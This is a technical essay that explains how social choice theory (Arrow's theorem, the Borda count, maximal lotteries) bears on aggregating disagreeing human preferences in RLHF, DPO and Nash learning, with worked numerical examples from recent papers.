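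Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that with the standard way of fitting a reward model, adding a copy of one answer can change the order of two others. In their example, annotators prefer a to b 64 percent of the time, b to c 64 percent of the time, and c to a 55 percent of the time. The fitted scores rank the answers by average win rate. If each answer counts as even with itself, the win rates add up to 1.59 for a, 1.50 for b and 1.41 for c. An exact copy of c adds 0.64 to b's total but only 0.45 to a's, so b overtakes a by 2.14 to 2.04.

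Developers could merge exact copies before training, but near copies, such as an answer with one adjective replaced by a synonym, are harder to handle. Procaccia and colleagues represent each answer as a point in a space where similar answers lie close together. An answer's weight is the share of the space that is nearer to it than to any other answer in the data. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights.

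In one illustration, three answers sit at corners of a square and have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a near copy of the third answer is added, it and the original together weigh 0.42, and the weights of the first two fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The researchers prove that under this weighting a sufficiently close copy has almost no effect on the learned rewards.

Another experiment tested the weighted method on answers to the request "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and played three types of annotator, who placed different importance on food, art and romance. Adding near copies of answers changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art under the standard method, but left the rewards roughly the same under the weighted method.

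The researchers present this as an illustration and draw no conclusion about how common the problem is in real datasets. Their proof also assumes many comparisons of every pair of answers, but in practice each answer may appear in only one comparison.

The method also assumes that people value neighbouring answers similarly. Two medical answers that differ by one digit in a dose could be close together in the space, though one is safe and the other dangerous. The weighting gives a lot of influence to an answer that is far from all the others, regardless of its quality.

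### Ways out and their costs

Arrow described his conditions as value judgements, so a developer can reasonably reject one of them. The obvious candidate is unrestricted domain, since real people don't hold every possible combination of preferences. For example, their preferences may be single-peaked, meaning that the options can be arranged along a line so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less and less in each direction. If so, and the number of people is odd, pairwise majorities never form a cycle, and the median favourite is the Condorcet winner.

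Both running examples are single-peaked, with red between blue and green in the first and B between A and C in the second. The median favourites are blue and B. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that the three-person cycle is not single-peaked on any line. Each of its three options is somebody's last choice, but nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle option last.

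Choosing the median is also strategyproof here. Suppose five annotators want answers of 50, 100, 150, 300 and 400 words. The median is 150 and the mean is 200. If the annotator who wants 400 words asks for 1,000, the mean rises to 320 but the median stays at 150.

Single-peaked preferences require everyone to see the options along the same line. Length may provide such a line, but answers about abortion differ in tone, content and politics at once. The developer also needs a suitable voting rule, because the Borda count can fail independence even when every ranking is single-peaked, as in the example where green moves from second place to last.

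A developer could instead weaken independence, which Conitzer and colleagues regard as the general lesson of the research that followed Arrow. The weaker version in *Aggregation* allows the group's choice between two options to depend on how many other options each person ranks between them. The Borda count meets this condition and the rest of Arrow's conditions. In lecture slides published by ICMS, a mathematics research centre in Edinburgh, Eric Maskin argues that Arrow's version is unjustifiably strong. He shows that only the Borda count satisfies a modified version together with May's conditions for majority rule and a weak consistency condition. However, the Borda count has the problems seen in the green example, where the choice of options, copies of an option, or false rankings can decide the winner.

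Relaxing the social ordering condition achieves less. Gibbard showed that if the social ranking can tie A with B and B with C while placing A above C, every rule that meets Arrow's other conditions gives each member of some group a veto.

Another way to avoid these limits is to use chance. Random dictatorship picks one person at random and adopts that person's favourite, so nobody gains by lying and everyone has equal power before the draw. But it never picks a compromise that is nobody's first choice.

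It also needs to know people's first choices, which pairwise data may not reveal, as *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out. If half of a population ranks A over B over C and the other half ranks C over B over A, every pairwise vote is a tie. Every pairwise vote is also a tie if half rank B over A over C and half rank C over A over B, but the first choices that went to A now go to B. Kim and colleagues therefore propose a method that works from pairwise data and caps the chance of winning that a group can give its favourite by lying. People may still have a reason to lie, but the cap rises with the group's share of the population, so a small group can't take over the result.

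The last option is to collect more than rankings. Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's impossibility result no longer holds if the rule can use welfare information that is comparable between people, though it is disputed whether such comparisons mean anything. Richer information doesn't remove the incentive to lie, since the annotator who faked a dislike of the second feature was misreporting how strong their preferences were.

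### Whether an AI can be aligned with everyone

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, draws from these results the much stronger conclusion that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible". Mishra infers from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule lets developers train an AI system while treating all annotators equally, and uses a theorem of Sen's to argue that such training can't respect the private preferences of more than one person.

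Arrow's theorem shows that no rule meets all five conditions. It does not concern uniqueness, and a developer who drops independence has several usable rules to choose from. Mishra is right that those rules can disagree, but the paper's example mislabels them. Mishra describes plurality as choosing an option with 30 percent of the first choices over one with 45 percent, but the option with 30 percent is the instant-runoff winner.

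Sen's theorem on personal freedom shows that a group cannot always let two or more people each decide one private matter and also follow every unanimous preference. In the standard example, which *Aggregation* retells, a prude and a lewd person share a controversial book. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd person read it. The lewd person would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each decides about his own reading, the group must rank nobody reading above the prude reading, and the lewd person reading above nobody reading. But both prefer the prude reading to the lewd person reading, so the group's ranking forms a cycle.

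Mishra adapts this to three statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it isn't, and that the matter is complicated. One annotator ranks "complicated" first, "fascist" second and "not fascist" last. The other ranks "not fascist" first, "complicated" second and "fascist" last. The only preference they share is for "complicated" over "fascist". The second annotator's ranking respects that preference and both of the individual rights in the example, so the example doesn't contain the inconsistency Mishra claims to find.

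The theorem still holds without this example, but it doesn't support such a broad conclusion. Sen's conflict arises when people care about what others read or do and the group has to settle on one outcome for everybody. An assistant can give different users different answers on private matters, so the problem is confined to cases where people object to what others receive, such as instructions for building a bomb.

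Both theorems also show only that every rule fails for some possible preferences. Mishra concludes that any system trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect, but whether that is true depends on what users actually want. Ordinary disagreement already makes it impossible to align an AI with everyone if that means giving all of them their first choice, as the group of five shows, but neither theorem rules it out if it means finding a compromise that people can accept.

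Mishra recommends that developers publish their voting rules and build systems for narrower groups of users. Publishing the rules makes sense because the choice of rule can change the result, and outsiders can't check it otherwise. Narrower groups help only if their members' preferences are more alike, since Arrow's theorem applies to any group of two or more people choosing among three or more options.

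## Why a reward model trained on many people acts as a Borda count

Mishra advises developers to publish their voting rules, but they can do so only if they know which rule they use. The standard recipe for RLHF has no explicit voting step, yet fitting one set of scores to people who disagree requires some way of settling their disagreements. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that under idealised conditions the training settles them by the Borda count.

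### The theorem and its conditions

Siththaranjan and colleagues start from "hidden context", their term for anything that affects a judgement but isn't an input to the reward model. The main example is the annotator's identity, since developers usually pool judgements anonymously. Other examples are the instructions an annotator was following and a momentary lapse of attention.

An answer's win rate against another answer is the share of judgements that prefer it. According to the theorem, one answer gets a higher score than another exactly when its average win rate against the other answers is higher. Ranking by average win rate gives the same order as ranking by Borda points. In the group of five, red's win rates add up to 1.4, which is its 7 points divided by five people.

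The proof assumes unlimited data, so the shares in the dataset equal those in the population. It also assumes that developers pick the pairs uniformly at random from a finite set of answers, and that the reward function can give any answer any score, regardless of the scores of similar answers.

The central equation is older than RLHF. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Zermelo and reports that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently. But those early versions assumed that the Bradley–Terry formula correctly describes how people choose. The theorem matters for RLHF because it still holds when the formula is wrong, as it generally is when people have different values.

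### Predicted wins and actual wins

The proof needs only the slope of the training penalty. Write r(A) for the score of answer A, p(A, B) for the share of judgements that prefer A to B, and σ(x) for 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the Bradley–Terry probability for a score gap of x. The average penalty for one pair is

−p(A, B) log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − p(B, A) log σ(r(B) − r(A))

A small increase in r(A) changes this penalty at a rate of σ(r(A) − r(B)) − p(A, B), which is the predicted win rate minus the actual one. At the best-fitting scores, no small change to r(A) can reduce the total penalty, so these differences must cancel out across all of A's rivals:

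Σ σ(r(A) − r(C)) = Σ p(A, C), where both sums run over every other answer C

Training can therefore get individual pairs wrong, but each answer's predicted win rates must add up to the same total as its actual ones.

Suppose A scores higher than B. The model predicts that A does better than B against every other answer, and that A beats B more than half the time. A's predicted total is therefore higher than B's, and so is its actual total. Answers with equal scores have equal totals, so ranking the answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by total. The same argument works if the developer adds a penalty for large scores, which keeps the scores finite when one answer wins every comparison.

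For the group of five, the totals are:

- Red: 0.4 against blue and 1 against green, which makes 1.4.
- Blue: 0.6 against red and 0.6 against green, which makes 1.2.
- Green: 0.4 against blue and 0 against red, which makes 0.4.

The reward model should therefore rank red first, blue second and green third. Solving the equations with blue's score set to zero gives 0.31 for red and −1.24 for green. These scores predict the following choices:

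| Comparison | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

All three predictions are wrong, and the first reverses the majority's preference. Because each answer has a single score, the gap between red and green must equal the gap between red and blue plus the gap between blue and green. Scores that gave blue its correct 60 percent against both rivals would put red level with green, although all five people prefer red to green. The best fit spreads the error over the three pairs so that each answer's predicted total of wins matches its actual total.

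*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) presents the same five rankings as votes on favourite colours and calls a bias towards red counterintuitive, because three of the five voters put blue first. Defenders of the Borda count would accept red as a compromise, but a developer who uses the standard method gets red without having considered whether it should win.

A developer who preferred Copeland's rule or Kemeny's could still apply it to the same data. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count is the only rule awarding points by rank that a developer can calculate from pairwise shares.

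No real dataset meets the theorem's conditions. Comparisons are limited, and a reward model can't score each answer independently because it scores a new answer by its resemblance to answers in the training data. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a reward function that is a weighted sum of features can't reproduce the Borda count, and such functions also fail in other ways. The theorem is best read as a description of the rule that training approaches as the data grow and the model becomes more flexible.

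### What happens to strong preferences

A second result in the same paper shows what the Borda count does to people's utilities. Let uᵢ(A) be person i's utility for answer A, and let Fᵢ(x) be the share of all the answers that person i values below x, with ties counting half. Then

Borda score of A = the average over all people of Fᵢ(uᵢ(A))

The Borda count converts each person's utility for an answer into a percentile among that person's utilities for all the answers, then averages the percentiles across people. Someone who values three answers at 0, 1 and 2 therefore has the same effect on the result as someone who values them at 0, 1 and 1,000. If a person's utilities follow a bell curve, a small improvement to a middling answer moves it past many others, while a large improvement to an answer near the top moves it past very few. The Borda count therefore gives extreme utilities less weight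 than averaging the utilities directly would.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that helps American high-school students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 percent of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility by reading about the grant, while the other 20 percent gain 20 units because they learn how to afford college. If those units are comparable across users, mentioning the grant raises average utility by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2. But mentioning it wins only 20 percent of comparisons, so the reward model scores it 1.39 below leaving the grant out, and would do so even if low-income students gained 2,000 units.

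With two options, the Borda count and majority rule always agree, so this example is also a problem for majority rule. They disagree in another example from the paper, which has three answers. Answer a has a utility of 10 for 60 percent of people and 0 for the rest, b has a utility of 3 for 90 percent and 1 for the rest, and c has a utility of 2 for everyone. The average utilities are 6 for a, 2.8 for b and 2 for c. Majorities prefer the answers in the same order, with 60 percent preferring a to b, 60 percent preferring a to c, and 90 percent preferring b to c. But b's win rates against the other two answers add up to 1.3 and a's add up to only 1.2, so the reward model ranks b first. Majority votes on each pair would choose a, the answer with the highest average utility.

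Damping extreme preferences can also be an advantage. The researchers warn that catering to whichever group has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Under average utility, a small group that wanted a chatbot to insult its opponents would outweigh everyone else if it wanted this badly enough, whereas a percentile can't exceed 100 however strong the preference. The damping is a fault when strong preferences reflect a serious need, as in the Pell Grant case, but comparisons don't show whether they do.

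### When comparisons reveal average utility

Ranking answers by Borda count sometimes gives the same order as ranking them by average utility. Suppose each person's utility for an answer is that answer's average utility plus a personal deviation, and that the deviations for all answers are drawn independently from the same distribution. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild restrictions on the shape of that distribution, the reward model then ranks answers by average utility. An answer with a higher average has the same spread of utilities as the others, shifted upwards, so it wins comparisons more often.

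This assumption is reasonable when the deviations come from hurried reading or random mistakes. It fails when some answers divide people more than others, as the Pell Grant information does. It also fails when a person's deviations are related, as when someone who likes one answer for its politics tends to like others for the same reason.

A small simulation shows how far the Borda count can depart from average utility. The options are the numbers from 0 to 1. Everyone values an option below 0.8 at its number. For options from 0.8 upwards, one half of the population values them at twice their number and the other half values them at zero, so the average utility of every option equals its number. The option at 0.9 is at the 90th percentile for the first half and at the 10th for the second, who rank it tied for last, so its average percentile is 50. The option at 0.4 also averages 50, because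 it is at the 40th percentile for the first half and at the 60th for the second, who rank the high numbers below it. The two options therefore tie under the Borda count, although their average utilities are 0.9 and 0.4. A model trained on comparisons from this simulated population gave scores that closely followed the Borda count and departed from average utility.

A better algorithm can't fix this in general. Suppose the first of two answers is worth 0 to everybody. In one population, half the people value the second answer at 3 and half at −1, for an average of 1. In another, half value it at 1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. In both populations, half the people choose each answer. Any algorithm that receives only these choices must produce the same ranking for both populations, so its ranking is wrong for at least one of them.

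This proof assumes that people always choose what they prefer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they sometimes don't, but they choose more consistently when the gap in utility is larger. One person's repeated choices therefore reveal how strong their preference is, but pooling choices from different people loses this information. Suppose 80 percent of people value A 1 unit above B, and the other 20 percent value B 6 units above A. B has the higher average utility by 0.4 units, but A wins about 59 percent of comparisons. A would win about the same share if everyone valued it 0.34 units above B, but then A would have the higher average.

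Procaccia and colleagues proved the impossibility for annotators whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extended it to any continuous relation between utility and the probability of a choice, and one of its proofs uses a version of Arrow's theorem. All these results concern anonymous comparisons, so they do not cover what a developer could learn by tracking who made each judgement or by asking people for more than a choice.

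### Which answers the annotators compare

Language models produce some kinds of answer much more often than others, so in practice developers don't pick pairs uniformly from a fixed list. Halpern and colleagues prove the theorem for any such distribution of answers. In this version, an answer's Borda score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a candidate drawn from that distribution, so a rival that appears twice as often counts twice as much.

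In the group of five, suppose blue and red appear equally often and green's share varies. Red beats green by a larger margin than blue does, so frequent comparisons with green help red. Red gets the higher score if green makes up more than 20 percent of the candidates, and blue does if green makes up less, even though the five people's rankings are the same in both cases. The effect of near-duplicate answers is a special case, since copies increase the share of one kind of answer.

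The Pell Grant result can change in the same way. Suppose the developer adds four answers about other kinds of financial aid. High-income students like these even less than the Pell Grant information, while low-income students rank them between the Pell Grant information and the answer that leaves it out. If all six answers are equally common, the Pell Grant information now ranks higher, because its win rates add up to 4.2, against 4.0 for leaving it out. These four answers happen to reflect how much low-income students care, but a different four could have increased the original lead of the answer that leaves the information out.

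A very small change in the candidate answers can change which one the reward model prefers. Shirali and colleagues describe two equally common types of user. The first type values three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the second at 3, 9 and 4, so the second answer has the highest average. The first two answers appear equally often. When the third answer's share of the candidates rises from 2 to 4 percent, the learned preference switches from the second answer to the first. They stress that this would happen even with infinite data, so collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not correct it.

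They found the same sensitivity in opinion data. In a Pew Research Center survey, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider buying an electric vehicle. The researchers estimated utilities for Republicans, Democrats and people with neither leaning, and treated the possible replies as options for the whole group. With equal sampling, the Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, although it was only each group's second or third preference. Average utility was highest for "not at all likely". A moderate change in how often each reply appeared as the alternative in comparisons also changed the Borda winner. The utilities were inferred from how often people gave each reply, so the result shows that the ranking is unstable, but not which reply would be best for the group.

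When pairwise majorities form a cycle, sampling alone can decide the result. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses this case to show that the learned reward depends on the comparisons in the dataset. In the three-person cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, equal sampling produces a three-way tie. If C appears more often than the other two, B comes first because it beats C.

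### Direct preference optimisation

Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons. DPO still acts as a Borda count because it minimises the same penalty.

The link comes from the last step of RLHF, which usually rewards high-scoring answers while penalising the language model for moving too far from its starting point. The best solution to that problem has a known form:

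new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(k × score)

The number k sets how strongly training favours high scores. Rearranging the formula gives an answer's score, up to a constant, as the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its starting probability, divided by k. DPO replaces the score in the Bradley–Terry penalty with this expression and trains the language model to minimise the penalty. Shirali and colleagues show that, with enough data, the answers whose probability grows by the largest factor are those with the highest Borda scores, calculated over whichever candidates the annotators compared.

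The Borda count thus determines how much each answer's probability changes, so the answer with the highest count may still be rare after training if it started out very rare. But Halpern and colleagues point out that strong optimisation can turn a small difference in scores into a large one in behaviour. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to give the blue, red and green answers, which have the scores calculated above. If k is 1, it ends up giving red 51 percent of the time, blue 38 percent and green 11 percent. If k is 10, it gives red about 95 percent of the time, although three of the five annotators prefer blue.

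In another example from Shirali and colleagues, DPO favours an answer that nobody strongly wants. One type of user values long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. A second type values short summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and long ones at 0, and a third values medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. All three types are equally common. Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, against 1 for medium ones, but DPO favours medium. A developer may want this result if every user has to get the same length, but a model that can ask users which length they prefer doesn't need to compromise.

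### One judge for each pair

RLHF works well even though it can rank a Condorcet winner below another answer. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that this problem depends on several people judging the same pair, whereas in practice usually at most one person does. Every win rate in the dataset is then either 1 or 0, and an answer's total is the number of rivals it beat. An answer that beat every rival has the highest possible total, so the reward model ranks it first. The researchers conclude that RLHF satisfies Condorcet consistency, the requirement that a Condorcet winner always comes first, under conditions that often hold in real training.

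The conclusion is correct for the dataset, but under this assumption each "majority" is one person. A Condorcet winner is then an answer that happened to win every comparison it appeared in, each judged by a single person. It may not be the answer that most of the population prefers.

Suppose the developer compares each of the three pairs once, drawing an annotator at random from the group of five each time. Red always beats green, and blue beats each of the others with probability 0.6. Blue wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.36, while red wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.4. With probability 0.24, the three judgements form a cycle. The data satisfy the assumption of Xiao and colleagues, yet red is more likely than blue to be the Condorcet winner in the data, even though blue is the Condorcet winner among the five people.

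The assumption also treats each pair separately, but a reward model learns from many similar pairs at once. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) study this in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. Before scoring an answer, a reward model converts it into a list of numbers that represents its features, and answers with the same numbers must get the same score. When the model can't tell comparisons apart, it fits the average of the judgements. If a hundred people each judge a slightly different version of blue against red and the model can't distinguish the versions, the effective win rate is close to 60 percent again, and the argument for the Borda count applies.

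Dong and colleagues also show that a more detailed representation does not always help. It loses less information from merging different answers, but it also exposes more cycles, which no set of scores can fit. In their experiments on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. The level of detail is therefore another technical choice that affects how a model combines preferences.

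When several people judge each pair, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing their votes with a single label for the majority's choice before training. The reward model then follows Copeland's rule, which puts blue first in the group of five. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments already merge labels this way and treat the minority's votes as noise. Two companies with identical judgements could therefore train models that favour different answers if only one merged the votes first.

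Xiao and colleagues use their result to explain RLHF's practical success, but there is a simpler explanation. Halpern and colleagues note that RLHF has succeeded on tasks where annotators largely agree. If nearly everyone prefers the same answers, all the rules considered so far give much the same result, so success on these tasks is weak evidence about how well RLHF works when people disagree.

### Detecting disagreement in the data

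A developer can at least try to find out where annotators disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of possible utilities instead of a single score. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, which describe a bell curve. The predicted probability that an annotator prefers A to B is then

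Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. A large standard deviation pulls the prediction towards 50 percent. In a second version, the model assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced utility values, so it can also represent an answer that people either love or hate.

Training finds the ranges that best explain the comparisons. The researchers summarise a whole dataset with explained variance, or r², which is the variance of the mean utilities across answers divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance within answers. A value near 1 means that the answer accounts for almost all the variation in utility, while a low value suggests hidden context.

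The researchers tested the method on a public dataset from Anthropic in which some annotators chose the more helpful and honest answer and others the less harmful one. Mixing the two parts hides which criterion each annotator used. At first the models could predict the criterion from the request, because most requests in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the original annotators, its labels matched theirs 63 percent of the time.

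| Training data | r², bell-curve version | r², ten-value version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, r² is clearly lower for the mixed data, so the method detected the conflict without any information that there were two criteria. But the values depend heavily on the version. A developer who saw only an r² of 0.53 couldn't tell whether it came from the bell-curve version on mixed data or the ten-value version on harmlessness data alone. The measure is useful for comparing datasets under one version, but no fixed value shows that a dataset has too much disagreement.

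The researchers also used the ranges to make the reward model more cautious. They collected 187 pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which are requests designed to get around a model's safety training. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer higher in 25 percent of pairs. For the ten-value version, the figure was 32 percent when they ranked answers by mean utility. It was 13 percent when they ranked answers by a value near the bottom of each range, which penalises answers that people disagree about. With this more cautious ranking, accuracy in judging helpfulness on ordinary requests was 66 percent, compared with 68 percent for the ordinary model.

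Caution works here because the developer wants to avoid harmful answers, which score well on one criterion and badly on the other. In the Pell Grant example, the same rule could suppress the information even more strongly, because students disagree sharply about it and most would rather not see it. The impossibility result also applies to the ranges. The two populations with average utilities of 1 and −1 produce identical comparisons, so distributional preference learning would give both the same ranges. The method can alert a developer to disagreement, but it can't show which side has more at stake.

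## Training methods built on other voting rules

Standard training implicitly applies the Borda count, so several research groups have designed methods that deliberately apply a different rule. Most of these methods follow pairwise majorities, but one tries to give each group of people influence in proportion to its size.

### Maximal lotteries

A language model gives each possible answer with some probability, so a developer can train it towards a lottery over answers instead of a single winner. This is useful when majority preferences form a cycle, because any single answer in the cycle would lose a majority vote to another answer.

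The margin of A over B is the share of people who prefer A minus the share who prefer B. One lottery beats another if an option drawn from the first has, on average, a positive margin over an option drawn from the second. A maximal lottery is one that no other lottery beats. It is also an optimal strategy in a zero-sum game where two players secretly pick options and each scores the margin of their own option over the other's, so a player who uses it never loses on average, whatever the opponent does. A maximal lottery always exists, and a computer can find one quickly if the list of options is short.

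Suppose A beats B by 0.1 (55 percent to 45), B beats C by 0.2 and C beats A by 0.3. A player who always picks the same option loses to an opponent who notices. The player therefore needs probabilities a, b and c that break even against every reply:

- Against A: 0.3c − 0.1b = 0, so b = 3c.
- Against B: 0.1a − 0.2c = 0, so a = 2c.
- Against C: 0.2b − 0.3a = 0, which already follows from the other two.

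The probabilities must add up to 1, so A gets 1/3, B gets 1/2 and C gets 1/6. B is the most likely choice, and its only defeat is the narrowest of the three.

In the group of five, blue beats red and green by 0.2 each, so any lottery that sometimes picks red or green loses to always picking blue. The maximal lottery therefore always picks blue, whether or not green is on the list. Adding copies of an option doesn't change the other options' chances either.

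*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* recommends the rule for these properties and cites a 2020 proof by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt that only this rule satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to lotteries. The proof does not contradict Arrow's theorem because it restricts how people may compare lotteries.

Maximal lotteries also satisfy a version of reinforcement. If a lottery is maximal in two separate groups, it is also maximal in the combined group. The earlier example, in which six extra annotators turned blue's win into red's, is consistent with this because the two groups had no maximal lottery in common. The only maximal lottery for those six gives each colour a probability of one third, and that lottery was not maximal for the original group.

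Under this rule, as under instant runoff, extra support can hurt an option. If, in the cycle above, some people move C ahead of A and raise C's margin over A from 0.3 to 0.5, C's probability falls from 1/6 to 1/8 and B's rises from 1/2 to 5/8. Kim and colleagues list maximal lotteries as failing monotonicity, the condition that moving an option up in people's rankings never lowers its probability of being chosen.

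### Nash learning from human feedback

A developer cannot list every answer a language model might write and solve the game directly. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train the model towards the solution instead:

1. Developers train a preference model, which reads a request and two answers together and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first.
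2. The language model writes one answer, and an opponent, which is another version of the same model, writes a second.
3. The preference model's estimate that the first answer wins becomes the reward, and reinforcement learning makes winning answers more likely.
4. Training repeats these steps, aiming for a model that no alternative beats more than half the time.

The end point is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. It is also a maximal lottery, because a margin is twice the win probability minus one. *Jackpot!* proves this and shows that it still holds if people who are indifferent choose at random.

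Replacing the reward model with a preference model removes two problems of standard training. A preference model can represent a cycle, which no set of scores can. It can also learn that 60 percent of the group of five prefer blue to red, regardless of how often green appears in the data, whereas a reward model's scores depend on which answers annotators compared. But the preference model still needs enough comparisons of each kind to estimate these percentages well.

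Munos and colleagues illustrate the difference with three types of people, each indifferent except about one pair. The first type prefers B to A, the second A to C, and the third C to B. If the types make up 30, 35 and 35 percent of the population, a reward model ranks A slightly ahead, and strong optimisation then produces A every time. The equilibrium gives A and B a probability of 35 percent each and C 30 percent. These probabilities change gradually as the population changes, while the reward model's top-ranked option can switch abruptly.

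This smoothness depends on the cycle. Kim and colleagues point out that with two options and a 51 to 49 split, Nash learning always outputs the majority's option, and a shift of two percentage points reverses the result. A model trained this way is not generally more representative of a divided population.

Many algorithms for such games only guarantee that the average of all past versions approaches the equilibrium, so developers would have to store those versions. To avoid this, Munos and colleagues propose Nash-MD, which trains the model against a blend of its original and current versions. They prove that the final version converges in a simplified setting where training can adjust each answer's probability separately. The target also includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, so the result is a compromise between the maximal lottery and the original model's behavior.

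Nash learning needs more evaluations than a reward model. Scoring eight answers takes eight evaluations, while comparing every pair takes 28. Munos and colleagues tested their method on summarising text, with another language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. That is a reasonable check that the training works, but it can't show whether the method better serves people who disagree.

### Self-play

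Training two opposing models takes more memory than training one and is often unstable. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proves that one model is enough, because the game is the same for both players. In its method, self-play preference optimisation (SPO), the model writes several answers to the same request, and a preference model or a person compares them. Each answer's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

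A win rate resembles a Borda score, except that the answers it is measured against change as the model learns. Suppose a model at first gives blue, red and green equally often, and the group of five judges its answers. If a comparison between identical answers counts as half a win, red wins 63 percent of the time, blue 57 percent and green 30 percent. Training therefore favours red at first and makes green rarer. Once green falls below 20 percent of the answers, blue has the highest win rate, and further training moves the model towards blue. A standard reward model's scores are fixed before this stage, so they still reflect comparisons with green even after the model has almost stopped giving it.

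Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on simulated control tasks. When one reward explained all the preferences, SPO needed fewer comparisons than a reward-model method. When they combined groups whose preferences formed a cycle, SPO consistently found the equilibrium, while the reward-model method always settled on a single behaviour.

Their guarantee covers only the average of the successive versions, not the latest version. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that a simple form of self-play converges, but finds a possible stability problem and proposes a modified algorithm, Nash Prox, to address it.

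Self-play also needs judgements of new answers throughout training. People can rarely provide these fast enough, so a preference model usually does it instead, and its errors matter more as the answers become less like those it was trained on.

### A test with three colours

*Jackpot!* compares SPO with standard RLHF on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The researchers asked the model for its favourite colour and trained it on 2,048 simulated comparisons per experiment. They ran three experiments:

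- With the group of five's preferences, RLHF produced red almost every time and SPO produced blue almost every time.
- With green removed, both methods produced blue, so only RLHF's answer depended on the third option.
- With three equally common rankings that form a cycle, SPO gave each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on one colour, which happened to be green.

These results match the theory, but the test was easy. The researchers gave SPO the vote shares from the dataset, so it didn't have to learn a preference model. They also made a tenth of each training batch an even mix of the three colours and added a term that rewards variety. Both push towards equal probabilities, which is the correct answer in the cycle they chose. A cycle with unequal margins, like the one that gives 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, would have been a better test. The experiment also provides little evidence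 about long answers, where a model could exploit mistakes in a learned preference model.

### How common cycles are

Lotteries differ from ordinary majority rule only when no option beats all the others, so their value depends partly on how often this happens. Dong and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Liu and colleagues that the probability of a majority cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of annotators grows.

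Adding annotators does not by itself make a majority cycle almost certain. With three options and every ranking equally likely, the probability of a cycle levels off at just under 9 percent as the number of voters grows. It approaches one only if the number of options also grows, or if the population already has cyclic majority preferences, which a larger sample detects more reliably.

Language models have so many possible answers that cycles somewhere among them are likely, but a cycle among poor answers is harmless if a better answer beats them all. *Jackpot!* suggests considering the Smith set, the smallest set of answers in which each one beats every answer outside it. A maximal lottery picks only from this set. For example, a thousand good summaries of the French Revolution might beat all the bad ones without any single summary beating the other 999. How often the best answers to real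 requests form cycles depends on people's actual preferences, so a theorem about random preferences can't settle it.

### When scores depend on features

Maximal lotteries and the Borda theorem treat each answer separately, but a reward model calculates scores from features that answers share. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* studies the simplest case, in which the reward and each annotator's utility are both weighted sums of features. It requires unanimity, meaning that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher score. It also requires pairwise majority consistency, meaning that if the majority preferences form a ranking and some set of weights can produce it, the reward model gives that ranking.

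The paper proves that Bradley–Terry fitting can violate both, even if every annotator ranks every answer. A simplified version of its counterexample shows why. Three answers have different amounts of two features:

| Answer | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 1 |
| Z | 0 | 0 |

Two thirds of the annotators put a weight of 1 on the first feature and 2 on the second, so they rank X above Y and Y above Z. The other third dislike the first feature and ignore the second, so their ranking is the reverse. The best-fitting scores are 0.94 for X, 0.47 for Y and 0 for Z. The only weights that produce these scores are 0.47 on the first feature and 0 on the second.

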